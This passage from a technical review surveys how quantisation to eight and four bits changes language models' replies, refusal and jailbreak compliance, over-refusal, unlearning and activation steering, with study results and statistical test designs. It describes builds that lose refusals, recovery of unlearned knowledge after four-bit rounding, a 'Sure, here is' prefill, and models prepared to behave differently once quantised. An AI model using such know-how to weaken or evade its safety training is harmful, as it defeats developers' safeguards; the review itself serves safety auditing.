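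The eight-bit build made with mlx-lm changed by −1.3 points on the same prompts, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.0. Neither result establishes a shift, but both estimates are negative, and both are consistent with a real drop of two points.

### How a tiny change rewrites a reply

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Rounding the weights shifts all of these probabilities slightly. The text doesn't change when the top token is well ahead, because it stays on top, but the top two tokens can swap places if the gap between them is smaller than the shift.

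In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show the most likely next word changing between two runs of the same 16-bit model on different hardware settings. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two outputs differed from that point on, because every later token depended on the word the model had just written.

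Small chances of a swap add up quickly over a reply. If the chance $r$ of diverging is the same at every token, and 8% of replies are still identical after 128 tokens, then

$$(1-r)^{128} = 0.08, \qquad r = 1 - 0.08^{1/128} \approx 0.02$$

So a divergence rate of 2% per token is enough to change 92% of the replies. Half of them would diverge within 35 tokens, and a 1,000-token reply would almost always change. Llama-3.2-3B's figure of 35% implies a rate of about 0.8%.

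The rate varies from token to token. Most tokens, such as the end of a long word, are nearly certain, and the risk is concentrated at the few places where the top candidates have almost the same probability. Those candidates are often about equally good, which helps to explain how quantisation can change most of a model's replies with no measurable loss of ability.

This also explains why flips don't fall in proportion to the rounding error. With the same group size, four-bit error is about 17 times eight-bit error, but Kaya's four-bit builds flipped 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% of labels, only about two to three times as many as the eight-bit builds. Once two replies diverge, a smaller first difference can still change the later text just as much.

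### Which decisions flip

For a choice between two answers, the difference between their scores is called the margin. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) assumes that quantisation adds random noise to it. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a decision with margin $m$ flips with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. A decision with a margin close to zero flips half the time. At one standard deviation the chance is 16%, and at two it is 2.3%.

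The formula was tested on reward models, mostly in four bits. Across 30 combinations of model and method, at least 89% of flips had a margin below two standard deviations. In a related test, quantising Qwen2.5-7B to four bits changed 6.4% of its verdicts on pairs of answers. Its accuracy barely changed, because the numbers of verdicts that switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right were nearly equal (94 in one direction and 96 in the other).

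Eight-bit flips are also concentrated on questions where the original model was less confident. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) studied two decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the top option had a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 98% of the FP8 build's flips and all of the Q8_0 build's flips, none of which occurred where the original's confidence was above 0.663.

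*Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) gives a different account of what happens to the margins. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, the paper finds that quantisation shrinks margins roughly linearly, and that the fitted shrinkage predicts the flip rates of 16 models with a median error of one point.

Shrinking a margin can't flip a decision by itself, because half of a positive margin is still positive. Something else, such as noise or a constant push towards one option, has to move the margin past zero. But shrinkage leaves more margins close enough to zero for that to happen.

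Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the idea on a decision model with 421 million parameters. Margins moved by a roughly constant amount instead of shrinking in proportion to their size. When the researchers rounded the weights, a straight-line fit still predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.1 points. The result comes from one small model of a different kind, so it doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, but it suggests that shrinkage isn't universal.

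All these accounts agree that decisions with small margins flip first, but they differ on whether the flips should balance. Random noise flips about as many decisions one way as the other, provided that similar numbers of decisions have margins just above and just below zero. A push in one direction, such as towards refusal, would shift the overall results that way. Neither should much change a behaviour whose margins are all large. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses this to explain why quantisation can alter some of a model's behaviours and leave others intact.

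Khan and Tiwari also found that the INT8 option built into PyTorch, a standard software library, changed 30% of the model's decisions. Nearly all of these changes came from quantising one kind of matrix, the last in each feed-forward block. Keeping those matrices in 32 bits reduced the share of changed decisions to 2.9%.

### How much a 16-bit model varies by itself

A 16-bit model doesn't always reproduce its own answers either, even when it picks the most likely token every time. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digit from a + (b + c). The order of additions depends on the chip, how many chips share the work, and how many prompts the software processes together.

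Yuan and colleagues ran four models in twelve settings, which combined two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and three batch sizes. In BF16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model generated text that differed between at least two of the settings for over 90% of the problems in one maths test. With 32-bit arithmetic, the figure was 2.2%. The standard deviation of the model's BF16 accuracy across the settings was 9 points on a test with 30 problems and 1 point on a test with 500.

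These results mean that a difference in text doesn't prove that rounding to eight bits has damaged the model. They don't show that changing the graphics card matters as much as rounding, because the studies made different comparisons. Yuan and colleagues compared twelve versions of each reply, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, while Kaya compared two versions of at most 128 tokens.

Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the same 2,400 decisions through both of their models and varied one thing at a time. The table shows how many decisions changed. An engine is the program that runs the model, and a kernel is a routine for one type of calculation.

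| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp (BF16) | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM (BF16) | 0 | 4 |
| Engine (BF16) | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 (BF16) | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer (BF16) | 10 | 14 |
| BF16 to Q8_0, same engine | 21 | 25 |
| BF16 to FP8, same engine | 51 | 39 |
| BF16 to four bits, same engine | 139 and 139 | 84 and 136 |

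Q8_0 changed about 1% of decisions, slightly more than switching the engine or batch size did for the 27B model. FP8 changed about 2%, which is consistent with its coarser rounding and with this build also rounding the activations. The researchers had predicted that FP8 would be no noisier than restarting the server, but they report that this prediction was wrong.

On the full set of 31,275 questions, the 9B model's Q8_0 build made 83 answers worse and 82 better. The FP8 build made 193 worse and 129 better, a loss of 0.20 points with a 95% interval from −0.32 to −0.09. A test with a few hundred questions would almost certainly have missed this small loss. These full-set comparisons also involve a change of engine, but that change alone lowered the score by only 0.01 points.

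Several sources of variation can also partly cancel out. The 9B model's FP8 build differed from BF16 on 51 decisions when both ran in the same engine, but on only 47 when the BF16 model ran in another engine. A fair test of an eight-bit build therefore runs the original in the same engine, with the same batch size. The text can depend on the kernel as well as the eight-bit weights. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite an experiment in which two INT8 kernels running the same model differed on every generated sequence, although each reproduced its own output exactly.

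Most chat services also sample, meaning they pick the next token at random in proportion to its probability. When Kaya sampled from the 16-bit models on the 562 prompts, two runs of the same weights disagreed on 15.1% of labels for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Both figures are higher than the flip rates of the eight-bit builds without sampling.

### When flips add up to a shift

Kaya's study found real shifts in the four-bit builds. With the opening words supplied, four-bit Qwen2.5-3B complied with 24.2% of the requests, compared with 18.0% in 16 bits. Of the answers that flipped, 68 changed to compliance and 33 to refusal. On the jailbreak prompts, four-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, compared with 45.0% in 16 bits, with 54 answers changing to refusal and 13 to compliance. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points,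 so it had not become better at recognising harm.

Kaya tested whether any error of that size would have had the same effect, using 16-bit models whose weights contained artificial errors as large as those from four-bit rounding. The table gives the resulting shifts, in points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The real four-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
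| Shuffled or random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| The real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Random errors shifted the models in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the sign of the estimated shift, though neither reversed result is clearly different from zero on its own. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the pattern of rounding errors, which differs between builds. Applying half the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but raised its prediction error by only 0.005 nats per token, which a perplexity check would probably miss.

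The shift grew almost in proportion to the error, by 4.6 points per unit for Qwen and 7.2 for Llama. If that held for an error 17 times smaller, the shifts would be about 0.3 and 0.4 points. An eight-bit build has a different pattern of errors, so this estimate is only a rough guide to the size of the shift and can't be used to predict its direction. But it fits the eight-bit results and is a reason to suspect that most of the 2.8-point drop in the Q8_0 build was chance.

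Kaya also looked for the cause inside the models. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, and that moving the activations along it makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse. Kaya measured how far each build's activations lay along this direction just before the model began to write, and compared each measurement with the original model's.

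Four-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved away from refusal (−0.80), and the build with the reversed error moved slightly towards it (+0.13). For Llama-3.2-3B, the four-bit model moved slightly towards refusal (+0.13) and the reversed-error build moved slightly away from it (−0.13). All four shifts are in the direction that the models' behaviour would suggest.

However, the measurement predicted behaviour poorly, so researchers can't use it in place of testing what the model does. Qwen's four-bit build moved even further from refusal on the jailbreak prompts (−1.42), but its behaviour on them didn't change significantly. The Llama build with twice the error changed its behaviour the most, but its measurement moved in the wrong direction. Across all the builds of each model, the correlation between the measurement and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen, which could easily be chance, and −0.54 for Llama, which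 was barely significant.

### How to test for a shift

The best design gives both builds the same prompts and compares them one by one. Score each prompt +1 if its label changes from "refused" to "complied", −1 if it changes the other way, and 0 if it stays the same. The shift $d$ is the average of these scores. With a flip rate of $p$ and $n$ prompts, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p - d^2}{n}}$$

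If 10% of answers flip across 562 prompts with no net shift in the compliance rate, the standard error is 1.33 points, so the 95% interval is the measured shift ±2.6 points. Testing each build on a separate set of 562 prompts would widen the interval to ±4.5 points at a compliance rate of 18%.

The usual significance test, McNemar's, uses only the flips. If there is no shift, each flip is equally likely to go either way. A split like the 29 to 25 of Qwen2.5-3B's eight-bit build would then be common, but one as uneven as the 68 to 33 of its four-bit build would be very unlikely.

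A non-significant result doesn't show that two builds behave alike, because the test may have had too few prompts to detect a difference. Suppose a researcher tries 50 prompts and five flip, all from refusal to compliance. The compliance rate has risen by 10 percentage points. But if flips were equally likely in either direction, all five would go the same way one time in 16, so the p-value is 0.06, which is non-significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

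An equivalence test can show that a shift is small. The researcher has to decide beforehand what "small" means (Kaya used within ±5 points) and then check that the whole 90% interval lies inside that range. The test uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range, each with a 5% risk of error. By the formula above, the 90% intervals for the three eight-bit builds are roughly −1.5 to +2.9, −3.4 to +1.0, and −2.4 to 0. All three fit within ±5 points, but none fits within ±2.

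A tighter range takes many more prompts. For ±1 point with 10% flips, $1.645\sqrt{0.1/n}$ must be at most 0.01, which gives about 2,700 prompts. That is enough only if the measured shift is exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true shift is zero, the researcher needs about 8,600 prompts.

| Range | 10% flips: minimum | 10% flips: 80% chance | 3% flips: minimum | 3% flips: 80% chance |
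|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 110 | 340 | 30 | 100 |
| ±2 points | 680 | 2,100 | 200 | 640 |
| ±1 point | 2,700 | 8,600 | 810 | 2,600 |

The smallest prompt counts in the table are likely too low, since 30 prompts would contain only one flip on average. If a test includes several rewordings of the same request, the analysis should count them as one unit.

A build can pass an equivalence test and still differ significantly from the original, because a shift can be distinguishable from zero yet small enough to ignore. The 90% interval for Llama's Q8_0 build runs from about −4.7 to −0.9, which excludes zero but lies within the equivalence margin of ±5 points.

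Whether a difference is small enough depends on the original rate. Without the supplied opening, 16-bit Qwen3-4B complied with 0.4% of the harmful requests. A range of ±5 percentage points would allow an eight-bit build to comply more than ten times as often.

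## Does an eight-bit model keep its safety behaviour?

In most tests, eight-bit builds refuse harmful requests about as often as the 16-bit originals. None of the eight-bit builds in Kaya's study, for example, shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. One study reports much weaker refusal in INT8 models, but its figures suggest that rounding error was not the main cause. Most of the alarming results about quantisation and safety come from builds with four bits or fewer. There is much less eight-bit evidence on truthfulness, bias and toxicity than on refusal.

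### Refusal in 51 builds

Developers often check a quantised model's quality first and test its safety only if the quality looks suspicious. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether this shortcut is safe, using 51 builds of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Forty are GGUF files, the format llama.cpp uses, at levels from 16 bits down to roughly two. The other eleven are four-bit builds made with GPTQ or with AWQ, a method that protects the weights multiplying the largest activations.

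Kadadekar measured quality with three automatic scores. BERTScore compares a reply's meaning with that of a reference answer, ROUGE-L compares the wording, and the third score rates coherence. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. A build counted as a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points. Nine builds met this definition, and one more just missed the quality limit.

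| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, four bits | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, four bits | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, four bits | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ, four bits | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, four bits | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, four bits | −0.3 | −12.3 |
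| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, four bits | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

None of the ten is an eight-bit build. Seven have four bits, and the other three have roughly two or three (the digit in a GGUF name gives the approximate number of bits). Sorted by format, the results look like this:

| Format | Builds | Among the ten above | Largest change in judged refusal (points) |
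|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, four bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, four bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The eight-bit result is reassuring but imprecise. The changes in refusal rate for the list of ten are all multiples of 1/220, so each rate probably comes from 220 prompts. If 10% of the answers flipped, as in two of Kaya's models, the 95% interval around a measured shift would be about ±4 points. A change of 2.6 points could easily be noise, but the test could also have missed a real shift of that size.

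Kadadekar studied six models but compared only four Q8_0 builds with a baseline. The baseline was the model's 16-bit version where there was one, and otherwise the most precise build available. For the other two models, the baseline was probably the eight-bit build itself, so that build was not compared with a more precise version.

The four-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds lost far more refusals than two-bit builds did, so the number of bits can't fully explain the loss. Software might explain part of it, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in two others. In both four-bit builds, the 1B Llama model's BERTScore rose by more than 8 points while its refusal rate fell by over 60 points, and rounding rarely improves a model that much. A difference in how the programs format prompts could produce both changes, but this is only a guess.

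### A second judge and four internal measurements

Kadadekar used a language model, Gemma 3 12B, to label the replies, then had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 of them. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of these, and none of the ten builds changed category. Agreement was highest on bias (98.0%) and lowest on truthfulness (73.8%). Most disagreements about refusal involved harmful answers that came with a disclaimer, which Claude judged more strictly. Both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes, but a quirk of one judge is unlikely to have produced the ten cases.

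Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign inside the 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ versions of the models. He measured how uncertain each model was about its first token, how far its refusal direction had rotated, and how well its confidence matched its accuracy. None of these measurements separated the dangerous builds from the others. A fourth measurement showed that the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true in builds that still refused normally.

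A simple measure of how refusals begin did better. Builds that lost refusals also tended to stop using one standard opening phrase. A score based on this change and three related features flagged all ten dangerous builds and placed 23 of the 45 quantised builds in a low-risk group. Kadadekar tuned the score on the same builds, so it needs a test on new ones. Calculating it also requires the model's replies to harmful prompts, and anyone with those replies could count the refusals directly.

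The paper's other main result is weaker than it sounds. Kadadekar paired quality scores with safety scores in 36 ways, and in every pairing the correlation was positive for some of the six models and negative for others. But if quality and safety were unrelated, chance would produce mixed signs in any one pairing about 31 times in 32. The ten builds are better evidence that a quality test can't replace a safety test.

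### The study that found weaker refusal at INT8

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Q-resafe* that every quantisation method they tried made models less safe, at eight bits as well as four. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who compared INT8 with FP8.) They tested four methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Of these, only AWQ quantises a model without also fine-tuning it, so only its results come close to showing the effect of rounding alone.

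The paper measured attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Under an attack that changes the sampling settings to draw out harmful replies, the rate was 25.1% for the 16-bit Llama model and 39.1% for the eight-bit AWQ build, an increase of 14 percentage points. The paper also gives a rate of 0.3% for the original model, but that was measured without the attack, so comparing it with 39.1% overstates the effect of quantisation.

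The table averages the attack success rate, in percent, over the paper's six sampling settings.

| Model | 16-bit | AWQ, eight bits | AWQ, four bits | Patched, eight bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.6 | 34.6 | 36.4 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 9.7 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 9.9 |

An increase of 10 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma would be serious. It is also puzzling, because the four-bit builds did hardly any worse even though their rounding error should be about 17 times as large. If the harm grew in proportion to the error, as it roughly did in Kaya's experiments, an 11.8-point increase at four bits would correspond to about 0.7 points at eight. The cause seems more likely to be something both AWQ builds share, such as the conversion or the software that ran them, than the size of the rounding error.

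The last column of the table, by contrast, is evidence that rounding caused the harm. For these builds, Chen and colleagues kept the weights most important for safety in 16 bits and rounded the rest, and most of the harm disappeared. But their default setting counts 60% of the weights as important, and if they used it here, the patched "eight-bit" build averages nearly 13 bits per weight.

The other three methods fine-tune the model during or after quantisation. Even with ten harmless training examples, the eight-bit Llama builds complied with 15% to 42% of harmful requests under ordinary sampling, compared with 0.3% for the original. The training affected compliance much more than the number of bits did. Using four bits instead of eight added at most 2.3 percentage points for either model, while training on ten harmful examples rather than harmless ones raised the eight-bit Llama builds'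 compliance to between 65% and 83%.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separates these factors more directly. The researchers trained models on answers the models had written themselves, so the process included quantisation and the usual fine-tuning steps but hardly any new content. Safety declined slightly, much less than after training on new material. Quantisation might still make fine-tuning riskier, since *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that quantised models lose more of their safety during fine-tuning than full-precision models do. Anyone who fine-tunes an eight-bit model should retest its refusals afterwards.

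### Repairing a quantised model

The full Q-resafe method restores refusal by training the quantised model to imitate the original:

1. Both models answer the same set of prompts.
2. The software marks the original's answer as the better one in each pair.
3. It trains the quantised model to prefer the better answers, changing only the weights that most affect the model's predictions on a set of sample texts.
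4. It repeats the search for these weights from time to time, because training changes which ones matter.

With harmless training data, the repaired Llama builds complied with 1.6% of harmful requests at eight bits and 1.8% at four. The unrepaired builds complied with 10.5% to 41.7% at eight bits. Ordinary preference training, which updates every weight, worked as well in the four-bit tests but took three to eight times as long.

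Chen and colleagues based the method on the idea that a small share of the weights controls safety, which their results only partly support. When they updated the most important 20% of weights in a four-bit model, it still complied with 13.9% of harmful requests. Updating 40% reduced this to 5.5%, and they had to update 60% to come close to the result of updating all the weights.

### Beam's refusals and over-refusals

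A model can also become less useful by refusing harmless requests. Few audits measure this at eight bits, but Reflection tested all three versions of its Beam model on both harmful and harmless requests. It counted a reply to a harmful request as safe if the model refused or redirected the conversation, and averaged the results over conversation turns and categories of harm.

| | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 (four bits) |
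|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |

The FP8 version refused slightly more harmful requests and answered about as many harmless ones, whereas a model that had become more cautious overall would have refused more of both. The differences are probably noise, though. If 10% of answers flipped between versions, a shift of 0.8 points would need about 6,000 independent requests to reach significance.

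The developer ran this test on its own model, with its own prompts and definition of refusal. The test is still useful because Beam is very large and its FP8 version rounds activations as well as weights, whereas the eight-bit builds that Kadadekar and Kaya tested are much smaller and round only the weights.

At four bits, over-refusal changed in both directions in Kaya's study. Llama-3.2-3B refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but Qwen3-4B refused 8.6 points fewer of them. Four-bit Qwen2.5-3B refused 6.4 points fewer plainly worded safe requests, though this wasn't significant after correction. Qwen2.5-3B was also the model that continued harmful replies more often, so its drop in over-refusal may not be an improvement.

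### Truthfulness

Kadadekar tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. However, the published summary by format covers only refusal, and the two judges disagreed on about a quarter of the truthfulness labels, so the study provides little evidence about small changes in truthfulness at eight bits.

Some indirect evidence comes from TruthfulQA, one of the six tests in the V1 averages that Kurtić and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1. None of their FP8 or INT8 builds differed from the original by more than 0.6 points on that average. A large loss of truthfulness would probably have shown up, but a 3-point fall on TruthfulQA alone would lower the average by only half a point.

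At four bits, the quantisation method can make a large difference. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) assessed 66 quantised variants of four models. An earlier version of the paper used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Mistral-7B scored 0.718 in 16 bits and 0.708 with AWQ, but only 0.519 with another four-bit method, QUIK. Llama-3.1-8B varied much less, scoring 0.684 in 16 bits and between 0.655 and 0.672 in four.

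### Bias and toxicity

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an influential early audit, tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, stereotypes, fairness and ethics. It concluded that four-bit models were about as trustworthy as their originals, while three-bit models were clearly worse. Moderate quantisation sometimes improved scores for fairness and ethics. Eight-bit quantisation probably did these models less harm than four-bit, but the audit covers models from 2023, and Kadadekar's results show that a four-bit build can do much worse.

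Kadadekar tested bias with BBQ, a set of questions that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The judges' 98% agreement makes these labels the most dependable in the study, but the published results again don't report the eight-bit builds separately. Evidence on toxicity at eight bits comes mainly from steering experiments, which include unsteered INT8 models for comparison. Users who depend on a model's bias or toxicity results would have to test their own build.

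### Why audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested four-bit GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B and reached opposite conclusions. Kadadekar's build refused 20.9 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often, so it had become more cautious. With AWQ, Kadadekar found a 22.7-point drop in the refusal rate and Kaya found no significant change. They made their builds with different software, so the patterns of rounding error probably differed too.

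A conversion can also go wrong. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B predicted text so badly that Kaya left it out of the analysis. If an audit included such a build, the build's results would mostly reflect the faulty conversion rather than the effects of quantisation.

Kharinaev and colleagues found that no quantisation method was consistently safest across models and tests. In the earlier version of their study, QUIK produced the safest four-bit Llama but the least safe four-bit Mistral, while AWQ was safest for Mistral.

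How a model is prompted matters just as much. In Kaya's tests, four-bit Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts dropped by 10 points. When Kaya used the same build and jailbreak prompts but started every reply with "Sure, here is", the drop was only 1.3 points and no longer significant.

The choice of judge can change the measured size of an effect or hide it completely. Kaya used three sets of labels to measure the rise in harmful replies from four-bit Qwen2.5-3B. The rise was 6.2 points with labels from a general-purpose language model, 11.0 with labels from Llama Guard (a model trained to recognise unsafe text), and 19.4 with human labels, with a wide interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the gap came from unfinished replies. In Kadadekar's study, pattern matching and the language-model judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart for one build of Mistral-7B.

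Some safety tests can't detect even a drastic change in behaviour. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal behaviour deliberately removed. Tests with written answers distinguished it from the normal model, but a multiple-choice safety test did not. An audit that used only the multiple-choice test would therefore miss the same loss of refusals in a quantised model.

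Random sampling adds more variation. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models several times at the same precision. For Llama-3.1-8B, 5.1% of prompts got inconsistent labels at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and 23.6% did at temperature 1. At the higher rate, a comparison on 220 prompts would have a 95% interval of about ±6 points, which is wider than any eight-bit shift in Kadadekar's or Kaya's results.

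Temperature can also shift the average, but not always in the same direction. Larsen found the fewest harmful replies at temperature 1, perhaps because the replies were less coherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that a higher temperature made Llama-based models more harmful and had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones. An audit should therefore test the 16-bit and quantised models at the same temperature.

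In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested each precision at each temperature, which can show whether a model that is stable at temperature 0 becomes less safe when it samples. According to Kaya, they found that some quantised models refuse more often than the originals, and that safety labels change with the random seed and the temperature.

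### Is safety training more fragile than capability?

There are good reasons to expect that rounding would damage refusal first. Whether a chat model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply, so changing one of them can change the whole answer. After an arithmetic error, by comparison, the model often has a chance to correct itself. Refusal also depends heavily on a single direction in the residual stream, and developers usually add refusal late in training, after the model has learned most of what it knows.

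In some experiments, quantised models lost refusals but kept their general ability. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantised the key-value caches of eleven models, with up to 72 billion parameters, to low precision and tested the models on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals although its perplexity rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusal collapsed varied by four bits between model families, and the researchers found no setting that was safe for all of them. An eight-bit model with a low-precision cache could therefore lose refusals that it would have kept if only its weights had been quantised.

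But a behaviour can be sensitive to rounding without being systematically weakened by it. If rounding generally weakened safety training, Kaya's random errors should have made the models more compliant on average, but their average effect was close to zero. The evidence fits better with the view that rounding can easily make a model either more or less likely to refuse.

Quantisation changes the weights much less at eight bits than at four. If the neurons in Kadadekar's fourth measurement still had 1.39 times the normal error, the rough estimates for groups of 64 weights would put their error at about 14% at four bits and 0.8% at eight. Their extra error matters much less than the difference between the two formats.

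The refusal direction also survives. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), cited by Kaya, found that the direction in eight-bit models had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means that two directions are identical. However, a high similarity does not guarantee that a model will still refuse as often. Kadadekar found similarities above 0.97 in every four-bit build tested, including those that had lost more than half of their refusals. The direction can stay almost unchanged while the model's activations no longer move far enough along it to trigger a refusal.

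Actual refusal rates are better evidence. Apart from the AWQ results in *Q-resafe*, the eight-bit shifts reported in these studies are all under 3 points, and none is clearly larger than noise. This makes a hidden collapse like the ones at four bits unlikely for an ordinary, working eight-bit build. It doesn't show that safety is as robust as capability, because most safety tests use a few hundred prompts and would miss a shift of a point or two.

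### Does removed knowledge come back?

Developers sometimes try to make a finished model forget something, such as a copyrighted book or dangerous technical information, a process called unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the removed knowledge stays hidden after quantisation. With unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities, the 16-bit models still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, compared with 83% after four-bit quantisation. Eight-bit models behaved much like the 16-bit ones.

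According to the researchers, unlearning changes the weights very little, because larger changes would harm the rest of the model. If a weight moves by less than the distance between two neighbouring permitted values, quantisation often rounds it to the same number as before unlearning, which undoes the change.

A rough calculation shows why eight bits are safer. With 64 weights per scale, the step between permitted values is about 0.37 standard deviations at four bits and 0.02 at eight. If unlearning moves a weight by 0.01 standard deviations, the chance that its stored integer changes is the size of the move divided by the step:

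| | Step | Chance that the stored integer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Four bits | 0.37 | about 3% |
| Eight bits | 0.02 | about 50% |

At four bits, about 97% of the weights would round to the same values as before unlearning. The other 3% would jump by a full step, which would preserve the average change, but very coarsely. At eight bits, the stored weights follow the change much more closely, though an unlearning method that made even smaller changes could still fail.

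Four-bit rounding doesn't always undo safety training, although safety training, like unlearning, changes a finished model's weights by small amounts. In Kaya's study, the four-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. Safety training usually involves more data and larger weight changes than unlearning does, which may be why rounding doesn't simply reverse it.

Successful unlearning at 16 or eight bits is not evidence that the unlearning will hold in a four-bit copy that someone makes later. Someone can also deliberately prepare a model to behave differently once quantised, so developers must test the build in use.

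## Does activation steering work the same in eight bits?

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without altering its weights, by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream as the model generates text. It can make replies more cheerful or less toxic. Researchers usually develop these vectors on 16-bit models, so users of eight-bit models need to know whether steering still works and whether it does more damage than in 16 bits. In the few INT8 experiments so far, steering has worked about as well as in 16 bits. But those experiments cover only a handful of behaviours in models of up to 9 billion parameters, and none used FP8.

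### How a steering vector works

The usual recipe starts with two sets of examples, such as positive and negative sentences. The software runs both sets through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, often near the middle, and averages each set. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

While the model generates text, the software replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with

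$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way.

Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions. If the positive examples average (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the negative ones (1.4, 0.5, −0.2), the steering vector is (0.6, 0, −0.8), which has length 1. Adding it at a strength of 2 changes an activation of (1.0, 0.3, 0.2) to (2.2, 0.3, −1.4).

The same steering strength can affect one model's activations much more than another's. Bhandari and Wade, who studied steering in quantised models, measured the average length of the residual stream at the layer they steered and found it was 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 403 in Gemma-2-9B. A steering vector of length 8 would therefore be about 85% as long as Llama's average activation but only 2% as long as Gemma's.

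Steering is unreliable even without quantisation. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering vectors produced the intended effect on average but moved 29% to 43% of individual samples in the opposite direction. An eight-bit version can therefore match the original model and still steer poorly on some prompts.

### Where rounding can enter

If someone extracts the steering vector from the eight-bit model itself, quantisation in the earlier layers has already slightly changed the activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples, so an error that shifts every activation equally cancels out. Errors that vary randomly between examples have less effect on the averages as the sets grow. Only an error that differs systematically between the two sets remains, however many examples there are.

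Rounding also affects the later layers, which turn the steered activation into text. So even a vector copied exactly from the 16-bit model could have a different effect in the eight-bit one.

The eight-bit model might also need a different steering strength to produce the same effect, so comparisons at a single strength can be misleading. An eight-bit model that barely responds at a strength of 4 may respond normally at 4.5.

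### What LLM.int8() does to a steered activation

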